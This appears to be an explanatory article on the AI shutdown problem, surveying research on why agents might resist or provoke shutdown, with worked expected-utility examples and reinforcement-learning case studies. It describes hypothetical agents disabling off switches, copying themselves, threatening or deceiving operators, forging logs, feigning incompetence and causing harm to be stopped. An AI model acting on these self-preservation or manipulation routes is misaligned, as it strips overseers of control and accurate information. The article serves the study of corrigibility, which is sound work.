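# Resisting shutdown and provoking shutdown in AI agents: how the two incentives differ

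## The shutdown button and the two ways an agent can influence it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation and acting. Examples include a chess program and a language model that uses a web browser and a command line to fill in forms or repair software. The people who run an agent need some way to stop it, which researchers call a shutdown button even when there is no physical button. The shutdown problem, a topic in AI safety research, concerns agents capable enough to affect whether the button gets used. An agent can resist shutdown by making a press less likely or less effective, or provoke shutdown by making a press more likely.

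An agent can resist or provoke shutdown in pursuit of ordinary goals, without fearing death or longing for it. A few terms from decision theory help explain how.

### Goals as numbers

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An agent rarely knows exactly where an action will lead, so it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. If a delivery robot's utility function assigns 10 to an on-time delivery and 0 to a late one, a route with a 90 per cent chance of on-time delivery has an expected utility of 9, and a route with a 60 per cent chance has 6. A robot that maximises expected utility chooses the first route.

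Nobody can read a function like this off a current AI model, so assuming one is a simplification. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a perfectly smooth slope, and argues that anyone who cannot solve the easy case will do worse on the real one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses words such as "want" and "prefer" as shorthand for behaviour. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he says that the game-playing system MuZero acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent, and that a claim about what an agent wants need mean no more than that.

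### What the button is for

A button that stops a machine is useful mainly because the machine's goal may be wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They usually cannot be sure, because goals for complex work are hard to write down and a capable system may satisfy the wording in ways its designers never considered. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the shutdown problem formally in *Corrigibility*. They note that programmers currently handle a bug by stopping the system and changing it. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections, and they treat shutdown as the crudest correction, simple enough to study mathematically.

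Thornley adds that a working shutdown button would be useful even for an agent that does exactly what people want today. The agent may keep acting on their old wishes after they change their minds, and the button would let them retire it and build another.

The button poses no problem for a system like MuZero, which doesn't represent the possibility of being switched off and can't prevent it. It can pose one for agents with access to the wider world, whose "button" is often just a message. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents by inserting a stop request partway through a recorded task. Some requests were as plain as "Stop now, please", while others cited a production emergency or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. The signature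 check matters because an outsider can also plant a stop message in a file the agent reads.

So it matters who is authorised to press the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the child cannot judge when to use it. The button protects people only to the extent that the person pressing it has some idea of what is going wrong, so an agent can undermine that protection by giving the person false information, even if it never tampers with the button.

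"Shut down" also needs a definition, because an agent that halts one program while a duplicate runs elsewhere has not shut down in any sense its operators would care about. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks for an agent that suspends itself safely to disk without leaving a hidden copy to pursue the old goal.

### Why most goals give a reason to stay on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supplied the standard example. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This incentive comes from the task itself, and Russell is explicit that nobody built a survival instinct into the robot.

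Suppose delivered coffee is worth 10 to the robot, no coffee is worth 0, and the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it arrives. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Tampering with the switch would cut the chance of shutdown to 2 per cent, but the coffee would cool during the delay and be worth only 9. The expected utility of tampering is then 0.98 × 9 = 8.82, so the robot tampers. If the delay reduced the coffee's value to 8, tampering would yield only 7.84, and the robot would leave the switch alone. An agent that reasons this way will resist shutdown when the benefit of a lower shutdown risk outweighs the value lost by resisting.

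The argument also applies to goals that have nothing to do with coffee. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, uses the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. Philosophers and computer scientists call a sub-goal like avoiding shutdown instrumentally convergent because agents with very different final goals would all find it useful. Thornley's list of ways an agent could resist shutdown includes making promises and threats, copying itself to new servers, and blocking access to its power supply.

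In a longer version of his argument, in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says that machines will act to preserve themselves given "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, focuses on that qualifier, since an objective such as "get yourself shut down" is definite but gives no lasting reason to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, and respect for what people want may be among them. Showing that survival would help with one goal doesn't show that it would help with the whole set, because resisting a clear order to stop would damage the others.

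Thorstad is right about the gap, but the objection concerns how many agents will have an incentive to resist shutdown. The coffee robot still has one. More generally, an agent has a reason to resist shutdown to the extent that its goals, taken together, are better served if it keeps running. It likewise has a reason to provoke shutdown to the extent that being shut down serves those goals better.

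### When shutdown is the better outcome

An agent has a reason to get itself stopped if continuing to run would serve its goals less well than stopping. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) demonstrates this with a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its total future reward, where reward is a number it receives at each step. In the model, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero at every later step.

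Suppose such an agent expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.7 each. Living is worth 7 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the ten steps are worth −3 and death is still worth 0, so the same agent in the same environment seeks death at the first opportunity. Subtracting a constant from every reward usually doesn't affect an agent's choices, because every option loses the same amount. It does here because a dead agent takes no more steps, so the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows how its environment works avoids actions that lead to certain death when rewards are non-negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available when rewards are negative.

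A designer could therefore produce a shutdown-seeking agent by accident, through a choice of scale that seems minor. The same can happen to an agent with one score for doing its task and another for shutting down properly once someone presses the button. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how the two scores may start equal, but a setback in the task lowers the score the agent can expect from carrying on, so having the button pressed becomes the better option. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, cites earlier research showing that repeated interruptions during training can also teach a system that learns by reward either to avoid them or to seek them.

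Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, deliberately reverse the incentive by proposing agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The coffee robot stays on only as a sub-goal. Goldstein and Robinson's agent does useful work as a sub-goal, because people put obstacles in front of the shutdown button and remove them once the work is done.

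### Leave, prevent, cause

Thornley's model puts both incentives into a single choice. At some moment the agent can take one of three actions. It can *leave* the button alone, in which case people have full control over it and the chance of a press at the next step is *g*. It can try to *prevent* a press, which lowers the chance to *f*. Or it can try to *cause* a press, which raises the chance to *h*. The model requires only that

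0 ≤ *f* < *g* < *h* ≤ 1.

In the coffee example, *g* was 0.20 and *f* was 0.02. If the robot can reach its own switch and operate it without fail, *h* is 1.

These probabilities are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. An agent that overrates its powers of persuasion may try and fail to talk its operators out of pressing the button, but it has still chosen to prevent. The value of *g* can be anything between 0 and 1, excluding both endpoints. An agent that leaves the button alone accepts whatever chance of shutdown people's own decisions produce. In the basic version of the model, the three actions differ only in how likely they make a press. They do not affect what happens afterwards, so the model does not yet account for the cooling coffee. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse if it would reliably choose to prevent, and shutdown-seeking if it would reliably choose to cause.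 Thornley proves that which of these an agent does depends on which outcome it prefers.

The three numbers do not determine what counts as interference. An agent can lower the chance of a press just by doing good work, and nobody objects to that. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) counts manipulating the user to avoid an early shutdown as resistance, but not satisfying the user. Soares and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent takes extra trouble to make sure that a helper program it builds will also obey the button. This reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the button, without anyone losing control.

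### Five ways to bring about a press

The same difficulty appears on the other side, where actions that raise the chance of a press vary even more in character.

The most direct way is for the agent to press its own button. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent with access to its off switch simply to push it "and be done". This involves no deception or threats, and the usual loss is the work the agent would have done. But an agent can do much more harm by stopping while it steers a lorry than while it sorts photographs. The harm also depends on the method, and Conitzer points out that an agent bent on ending its own operation might do so by blowing up the world. Sometimes people would want the agent to press the button. A reader commenting on *The shutdown problem* on the online forum LessWrong imagines a dangerous situation in which no human can reach the button, and suggests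 that the agent ought then to press it with certainty.

An agent can also ask to be shut down and give its reasons. This makes a press more likely if the listener finds the reasons good, but it doesn't change who decides. Asking seems harmless, at least the first time. An agent that repeats the request every thirty seconds is wearing people down, and Goldstein and Robinson count annoyance among the means an agent might use to get itself shut down.

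An agent that tells its operators about an error in its own instructions may well get itself shut down, but the report is useful to them. Soares and colleagues want agents to repair a broken safety measure or at least notify the programmers, and in *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt ask that an agent keep people informed enough to request shutdown when they should. An agent that stayed silent to avoid influencing the button would fail its operators. But motive can still affect how an agent reports faults, since one that wants to be shut down may report every real but trivial defect in the most alarming order.

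An agent might also provoke shutdown through deception, by inventing a fault, forging a log file or pretending to be less competent than it is. Its operators then press the button when they would not have done so had they known the facts. They lose the agent's work and some of their ability to tell a sound system from a broken one. An agent that resists shutdown by hiding a real fault damages the same ability by making a broken system look sound.

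The worst way for an agent to provoke shutdown is to cause harm. Soares and colleagues raise this possibility for an agent that strongly prefers shutdown but cannot press the button itself. The button exists so that people can stop a system that behaves badly, so the agent can get it pressed by behaving badly. The harm could be slight, as in Goldstein and Robinson's example of an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing images until someone switches it off. It could also be serious, since an agent whose small offence gets no reaction has a reason to try a larger one.

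All five raise *g* to some *h*, so the probabilities do not distinguish an honest fault report from a forged one. Thornley's verbal description comes closer to distinguishing them. It says that causing a press, like preventing one, challenges human control over the button. Deception and provocation by harm clearly challenge that control, but an open request and an honest report do not seem to. An agent pressing its own button is harder to classify, because it takes a decision away from people while leaving them well informed about what happened.

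### If neutrality fails

The obvious goal is an agent that does not care whether the button is pressed and will give up nothing to make that more or less likely. Thornley (2025) explains why this is hard to achieve with ordinary preferences. If an agent is exactly balanced between a short working life and a long one, making the long one slightly better, say by adding a little more of whatever the agent values, means the agent now prefers it and may resist shutdown. The agent may instead seek shutdown if the short one is made slightly better. Thornley calls this balance "a knife edge" and expects that designers will rarely hit it.

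A designer who tries to make an agent exactly neutral about shutdown, and fails, will produce one that wants shutdown either too little or too much. An agent that wants it too little may keep running when people have good reason to stop it. An agent that wants it too much may quit when people need it, or hurt someone so that people will shut it down. If exact neutrality is not possible, the designer has to decide which error is preferable.

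## How payoffs decide whether an agent resists or provokes shutdown

If a designer tries to make an agent neutral about shutdown and narrowly misses, the agent may still leave the shutdown button alone. Tampering usually has some downside for the agent, which can outweigh a slight preference for staying on. Soares and colleagues built a small model for calculating exactly how far the payoffs must be from neutral before the agent interferes.

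### Three timesteps and one payoff

The agent acts at the first timestep. At the second, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. At the third, the agent acts again and can choose to shut down. The agent estimates how likely the programmers are to press the button after each possible first action.

The agent's utility function has two parts. If nobody presses the shutdown button, a task utility function determines the agent's payoff. The programmers wrote this function as a first attempt and don't fully trust it. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down and less for doing anything else, so it always shuts down. The problem arises at the first timestep, when the agent can still affect whether anyone presses the button.

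The size of *c* matters only once the programmers combine the shutdown function with the task function. Until then, a function that gives 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on ranks the two options the same way as one that gives 1,000 and 999. Combining the functions puts *c* on the same scale as the task payoffs, so the agent can trade one against the other.

Suppose the agent's default action has a task score of *v* if no press comes, and leaves the chance of a press at *g*. A preventing action lowers that chance to *f* but gets in the way of the task, so the task score falls to *v* − *k*. The first theorem of Soares and colleagues is that there is some threshold below which *c* makes the agent prefer the preventing action. The proof compares two expected utilities:

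default: (1 − *g*)*v* + *gc*

preventing: (1 − *f*)(*v* − *k*) + *fc*

Preventing is better when the second line exceeds the first. Collecting the terms in *c* and dividing by *g* − *f*, which is positive, gives

*c* < *v* − *k*(1 − *f*)/(*g* − *f*).

The second theorem is the mirror image. A causing action also costs *k* but raises the chance of a press to *h*, and the same steps show that the agent prefers it when

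*c* > *v* + *k*(1 − *h*)/(*h* − *g*).

Take a default action worth 10 if no press comes, with a press probability of 0.5. A preventing action is worth 9 and cuts the probability to 0.1, while a causing action is also worth 9 and raises it to 0.9. The thresholds are then 10 − 0.9/0.4 = 7.75 and 10 + 0.1/0.4 = 10.25. The agent prevents a press if *c* is below 7.75, causes one if *c* is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between. Expected utilities for three values of *c* show the switch:

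| Payoff *c* | Leave | Prevent | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 | Prevent |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Leave |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Cause |

So in this example, any value of *c* within a 2.5-point range is safe. The range exists only because the agent loses a point by tampering. If it loses only 0.5, the safe range shrinks to between 8.875 and 10.125. At a loss of 0.1 the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025, and at zero both thresholds meet at 10. A more capable agent can probably tamper at a smaller loss, so a payoff that stops a weak agent from tampering may fail with a stronger one. Soares and colleagues propose setting *c* equal to the best task score available without a press. This is the idea behind utility indifference, which corrects the agent's utility so that the outcomes with and without a press are worth the same to it.

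### Why the safe range is lopsided

The safe range extends 2.25 points below 10 but only 0.25 points above it, because tampering lowers the agent's payoff only if the agent keeps running and does the task badly. That happens nine times out of ten when the agent acts to prevent a press, but only one time in ten when it acts to cause one. If the action to cause a press always worked, the upper threshold would be exactly 10, however badly the action damaged the task.

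The gap widens for an agent that people rarely shut down. Suppose the default chance of a press is 1 in 100. A preventing action that gives up one point to remove this risk is worth taking only if *c* is below −90, whereas the causing action from the example is worth taking once *c* exceeds about 10.11. In ordinary operation, then, a mild liking for shutdown would be enough for such an agent to provoke it, but the agent would need a very strong dislike of shutdown to resist it.

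That conclusion depends on how the model subtracts points for tampering. If the agent loses one point for tampering whether or not a press follows, the thresholds in the original example become 7.5 and 12.5, and the lopsidedness disappears. A designer could try to arrange this by lowering the shutdown payoff whenever the agent has brought about the press itself, but would then have to define "brought about" in a way the agent couldn't get round. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of such penalties. They argue that an agent that still benefits from deceiving its programmers has a reason to look for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover.

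### The same result without numbers

The proofs above assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley's First Theorem applies to a wider class of agents, including some whose preferences no utility function can represent. It concerns the choice between leaving, preventing and causing described earlier, in which tampering is free. The agent must meet six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
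- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what would follow each action and judging its options by those predictions.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.
- If it values two prospects equally, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
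- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a smaller one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The proof treats each action as a gamble between these two outcomes. By the last condition, an agent that prefers to stay on chooses the gamble with the smallest chance of a press, and an agent that prefers shutdown chooses the one with the largest. This holds regardless of how strong the preference is, as in the earlier free-tampering example, where any payoff other than 10 led the agent to either prevent or cause a press.

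An agent with a preference about the button can leave it alone only if it violates at least one of the conditions behind the result. Thornley argues that an agent would be of little use if it couldn't think one step ahead or didn't care about improving its chances. The third condition looks easier to give up, since designers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering for its own sake, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough, because engineers can tell so little about what a trained system has learned.

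The theorem doesn't show which preference an agent will have, or whether it will have one. Thornley's other two theorems suggest that useful agents will often have a preference and will give something up to act on it.

### When a request to stop is evidence

Thorstad doesn't dispute Thornley's proof, but argues that it leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Thornley's theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone tells it to stop, but its preferences afterward are what matter in an emergency.

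A shutdown request can change an agent's preference by changing its beliefs. Suppose an agent's utility function assigns 10 to finishing a task safely, −90 to causing a disaster, and 7 to shutting down. The agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, so carrying on has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, and it prefers to stay on. It also believes that its operators would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of cases where disaster was coming and in 10 per cent of cases where it wasn't. If they ask, the agent raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or one in twelve. The expected utility of carrying on falls to about 1.7, so the agent prefers to shut down.

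Thorstad adds that a request changes the agent's options, because tampering with the button afterwards means defying an order. An agent that gives some weight to people's wishes will care about that change, so it fails Thornley's third condition and the theorem no longer applies to it.

The example assumes that the agent's own utility function counts the disaster as bad, but the shutdown button exists largely for agents whose utility functions fail to do so. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers assume they can correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The agent may study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it would still resist being turned off while it drugged people. It has no reason to treat their protest as evidence of a disaster, because things are going well by its own standard.

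Thorstad anticipates this reply and says it assumes an agent badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He adds that Thornley has shown only that it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want. An agent could fall well short of that and still stop when someone urgently warned it of a catastrophe.

He is right that the extreme assumption needs its own defence, but in the numerical example an agent could resist without being extreme. If it scored the disaster at −20 instead of −90, carrying on after the request would be worth 7.5, so it would still prefer to stay on. It would also prefer to stay on if it kept the −90 but thought its operators raised false alarms in half of all safe cases, because carrying on would then be worth about 8.2. An agent that cares about harm can therefore still resist, either because it cares too little or because it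 distrusts its operators' judgment. It can also act before any request arrives, for instance by keeping its operators from noticing the problem.

Even when Thorstad's argument works, an agent that has come to prefer shutdown and still meets Thornley's conditions will try to get the shutdown button pressed rather than stay neutral. Thorstad accepts this, and says that many agents would become shutdown-seeking after a request to shut down. He doesn't assume this is a fault when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

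### Zero as the default value of death

In the three-timestep model, the designer picks *c*. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards it receives step by step, the designer often sets the equivalent number to zero without thinking about it. Martin and colleagues explain how this happens with an idealized mathematical agent. The agent assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and those probabilities can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, since a dead agent observes nothing. It also receives no rewards, so death counts as zero in their model.

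Death implicitly gives a reward of zero, which is the worst possible reward when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward therefore made the agent in the earlier example seek death. The designer can undo this by giving death an explicit reward of 0 and subtracting 1 from that too. In the example, ten more steps of life are worth −3 after the subtraction and ten steps of death are worth −10, so the agent avoids death again.

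These results concern an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works. Martin and colleagues also study an agent that has to learn this, and find that it grows steadily more confident that it won't die, even when the danger is real. It can only make observations while it is alive, so it never collects evidence of its own death. It may still believe that some action it hasn't taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. No computer can run either agent exactly, and Martin and colleagues warn that practical systems may behave differently.

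### What trained agents do

Practical systems often also assign zero value to whatever follows the end of an episode, which is one run of a task from start to finish. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes this as standard practice. It makes ending look worse than it should if rewards are always positive, and better than it should if they are always negative. *ReBound* (2026), a study of fast autonomous driving, describes the same convention for collisions, where the learning algorithm counts no value after the crash.

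Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent can score highly in some Atari games when its only reward is 1 for every moment alive and 0 on death. In Breakout, for example, the agent has to hit the ball to stay alive, and hitting the ball scores points. They also note that an agent given negative rewards tries to end the episode as quickly as it can.

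Work on imitation learning isolated the effect more cleanly. In one common method, a classifier called a discriminator estimates how likely it is that a move came from a human or machine expert rather than the agent in training, and the agent's reward is higher for moves that look more like the expert's. Researchers can make this reward always positive or always negative, and both versions rank expert-like moves above others. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this choice matters by using an untrained discriminator that gave every move the same estimate. The positive version's reward was therefore the same at every step. With it, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop about a third as well as the expert, without using any demonstrations. Falling over ended the episode, so the robot had learned to stay upright to keep collecting reward.

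The same positive reward failed completely on a robot arm that had to finish its task quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. The agent could keep collecting reward by staying near the demonstrated states without finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues dealt with this by having the agent learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming that its reward is zero.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two failures survival bias and termination bias. They also worked out when an agent that earns a positive reward for each expert move does better by going in circles than by finishing. This depends on the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In their idealised case, circling is better once the discount factor reaches about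 0.62, and practitioners usually set it close to 1.

Their experiments used small grid worlds, some of which had wrong ways to end an episode as well as the right one. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward per step | Reach a goal | Unlock a door, then reach a goal | Open the red door out of four | Open the red door, then the blue | Cross a room with lava |
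|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, negative | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with positive rewards kept running until the time limit. A constant negative reward contains no information about the task, yet it produced perfect results in the simplest world, where the agent only had to reach a goal. It did worse where the agent first had to unlock a door, and in the worlds with other exits. In the four-door world, Jena and colleagues found that the agent headed for the nearest door regardless of its colour. Each figure comes from only 60 episodes, so small differences between the last two rows mean little, but the gap between positive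 and negative rewards is far too large to be due to chance.

Later researchers treat the effect as a known hazard. *LS-IQ* (2023), another imitation-learning method, drops the assumption that the end of an episode is worth zero. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deliberately uses the bias, choosing negative rewards for a landing task in which episodes usually end in success. Researchers can still trigger the effect by accident. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a small negative "fear" reward meant to steer an agent away from danger. The agent received it constantly, so continuing to play kept lowering its total reward, and ending the game became the best option.

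When death restarts a game, whether an agent seeks or avoids it can depend on what the agent is rewarded for and how much of that reward the restart offers. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe an agent playing the Atari game Road Runner that died on purpose in the first level so that it could repeat that level, where it could get more reward than in the second. Burda and colleagues saw the opposite in agents rewarded only for encountering things they couldn't predict. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so the agents experienced death only as a return to the start of the game. The agents avoided dying because they had seen the start many times and found nothing new there.

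A learned reward can also keep an agent from finishing its task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key. Getting the key would have ended the game, but the learned reward function also rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

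*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) gives a clear recent example from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each health point regained and minus 0.1 for each one lost. Once it had most of the achievements, it had little left to gain. Losing a health point and regaining it later was a slight net loss, because later rewards counted for less. Starvation took away health points one at a time, but walking into lava ended the episode with no penalty. Of 10,000 test episodes, 69 per cent ended in lava.

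In 72 per cent of cases, the agent's estimate of its future reward was negative just before it entered the lava. It was running low on food, water or energy in 99 per cent of cases, and was in full health in more than half. Some of those deaths may still have been accidents. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent got better at the two hardest achievements. The negative estimates are better evidence that the agent was choosing to end the episode, because a penalty would also make a careless agent more careful.

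The rule that negative rewards lead to early endings doesn't hold for all training. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a response. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that under one widely used algorithm, a negative reward then favours longer responses, because the algorithm averages the penalty over the response and a longer response dilutes it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) also attributes early growth in response length to negative updates alone. Although a long response isn't resistance to shutdown, designers can't predict an agent's behaviour from the sign of its reward without knowing how training uses that reward.

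None of these agents had a person trying to stop it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study a closer case, in which agents learn from emergency stops. In one task, a stop interrupts a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, and so never landed. Pronovost and colleagues explain that an agent can learn from a stop that it shouldn't continue what it is doing, but not what it should do instead. The agent's training had given it a reason to avoid being stopped that was separate from doing the task well, though it didn't tamper with the stop or deceive anyone.

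## Which influences formal definitions forbid, and why

The simulated lander avoided emergency stops by staying off the ground, without tampering with the stop mechanism. Whether it was safely stoppable depends on the definition. The main definitions all forbid some ways of resisting shutdown. Most also forbid provoking it, but others permit this, and one requires an agent to make sure that people ask it to stop when they should.

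### Definitions that forbid both

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in any other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
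5. Otherwise, it leaves the agent pursuing the task its programmers wrote down.

Under Thornley's three conditions, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Both lists cover both preventing and causing a press, but Soares and colleagues rule out incentives, whereas Thornley rules out attempts. An agent that would gain from a press but has no way to bring one about violates Soares and colleagues' requirement 3 but satisfies Thornley's condition. Soares and colleagues chose the stricter wording deliberately. They compare an agent that wants to resist but can't to a toaster that burns bread, and say that nobody would fix the toaster by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

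In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi turns the five requirements into scores. In the simplest version, the agent can act without permission, propose an action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. It gets +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, so switching itself off scores as badly as acting without permission. This score has so much weight that no success at the task can make up for a −1.

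Other scores reward the agent for keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth and limiting its side effects on the world. Nayebi says the side-effect score penalises the agent for raising or lowering the chance that the switch is pressed. But the suggested formula measures only the highest chance of shutdown that any human behaviour could produce, which is in effect whether people can still reach the switch. An agent that talked them into pressing it would leave that number unchanged. Nayebi relies on the truthfulness score to prevent this, but that score only measures whether each statement is true. An agent could still get full marks by reporting only real but trivial defects in an alarming order.

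In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong want a learning agent that will not learn "to prevent (or seek!)" interruption. They describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than it earns by sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted the outdoor work more. A robot could also learn to seek interruptions, for example if being carried indoors brought it closer to its next reward.

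Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The warehouse robot and the lander both fail this test, even though neither tampers with anything. Both would probably meet Thornley's condition, since neither tries to influence the person with the button.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions" and includes a small test for it. The agent crosses a grid, losing a point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. Half the time, a tile in a narrow corridor stops the agent for the rest of the episode, but it can take a longer route over a button that disables the tile. Leike and colleagues score the agent only on episodes in which nothing stopped it, where the detour loses points and gains nothing.

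The only control in this warehouse disables the stop, so the test can detect an agent that resists shutdown but provides little evidence about one that provokes it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the test with language models and has the same limitation. It defines safe behaviour as indifference to interruption, but the only violations it lists are disabling the off-switch and avoiding it.

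The table compares these definitions with two one-sided ones, by Thorstad and by Carey and Everitt in *Human Control*.

| Definition | Resisting shutdown | Provoking shutdown | What the rule applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Forbidden | Forbidden | The agent's incentives |
| Thornley | Forbidden | Forbidden | What the agent tries to do |
| Nayebi | Forbidden | Forbidden | Incentives, set through scores |
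| Orseau and Armstrong | Forbidden | Forbidden | What interruptions teach the agent |
| Thorstad | Forbidden in specified circumstances | Permitted | What the agent tries to do |
| *Human Control* | Forbidden when people ask for a stop or need one | Required when stopping is better than continuing, permitted otherwise | The effects of the agent's behaviour |

### Reasons for the ban on provoking

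Designers would forbid an agent from resisting shutdown because a shutdown button protects nobody if the agent can block it. The ban on provoking shutdown needs more justification. Soares and colleagues defend it mainly by citing the danger that an agent unable to reach its own button will do harm to get someone else to press it. This safety reason applies only to agents that would do such harm.

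A broader safety reason is that people should decide when an agent stops, even if the agent would decide well itself. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It stops exactly when the user is better off without it, so the user gets good results but has no control. If the user came to care simply about being obeyed, the chatbot would let them down every time. Similarly, an agent that presses its own shutdown button at well-chosen moments may give people good results without giving them control.

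The argument from control supports banning only some ways of provoking shutdown, such as deception, because an open request or an honest fault report leaves the decision with people. The two-sided definitions are broader and forbid the incentive to provoke shutdown in any way.

An agent that gets its own button pressed also destroys information about whether it is faulty. Suppose one agent in ten has a serious fault, and operators press the button for 90 per cent of faulty agents and 10 per cent of sound ones. After a press, the chance that the agent is faulty is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent, so the agent is well worth investigating. If every agent gets its own button pressed, that chance is only 10 per cent, and engineers will examine nine sound agents for each faulty one. Resistance destroys information too. Normally, an agent whose button nobody has pressed has only about a 1 per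 cent chance of being faulty. If every agent blocks presses, that chance stays at 10 per cent.

The damage depends on people not knowing what caused the button press. If they can see from a log that the agent pressed its own button, they at least learn something about its preferences. Like the control argument, the information argument is therefore strongest against covert provocation.

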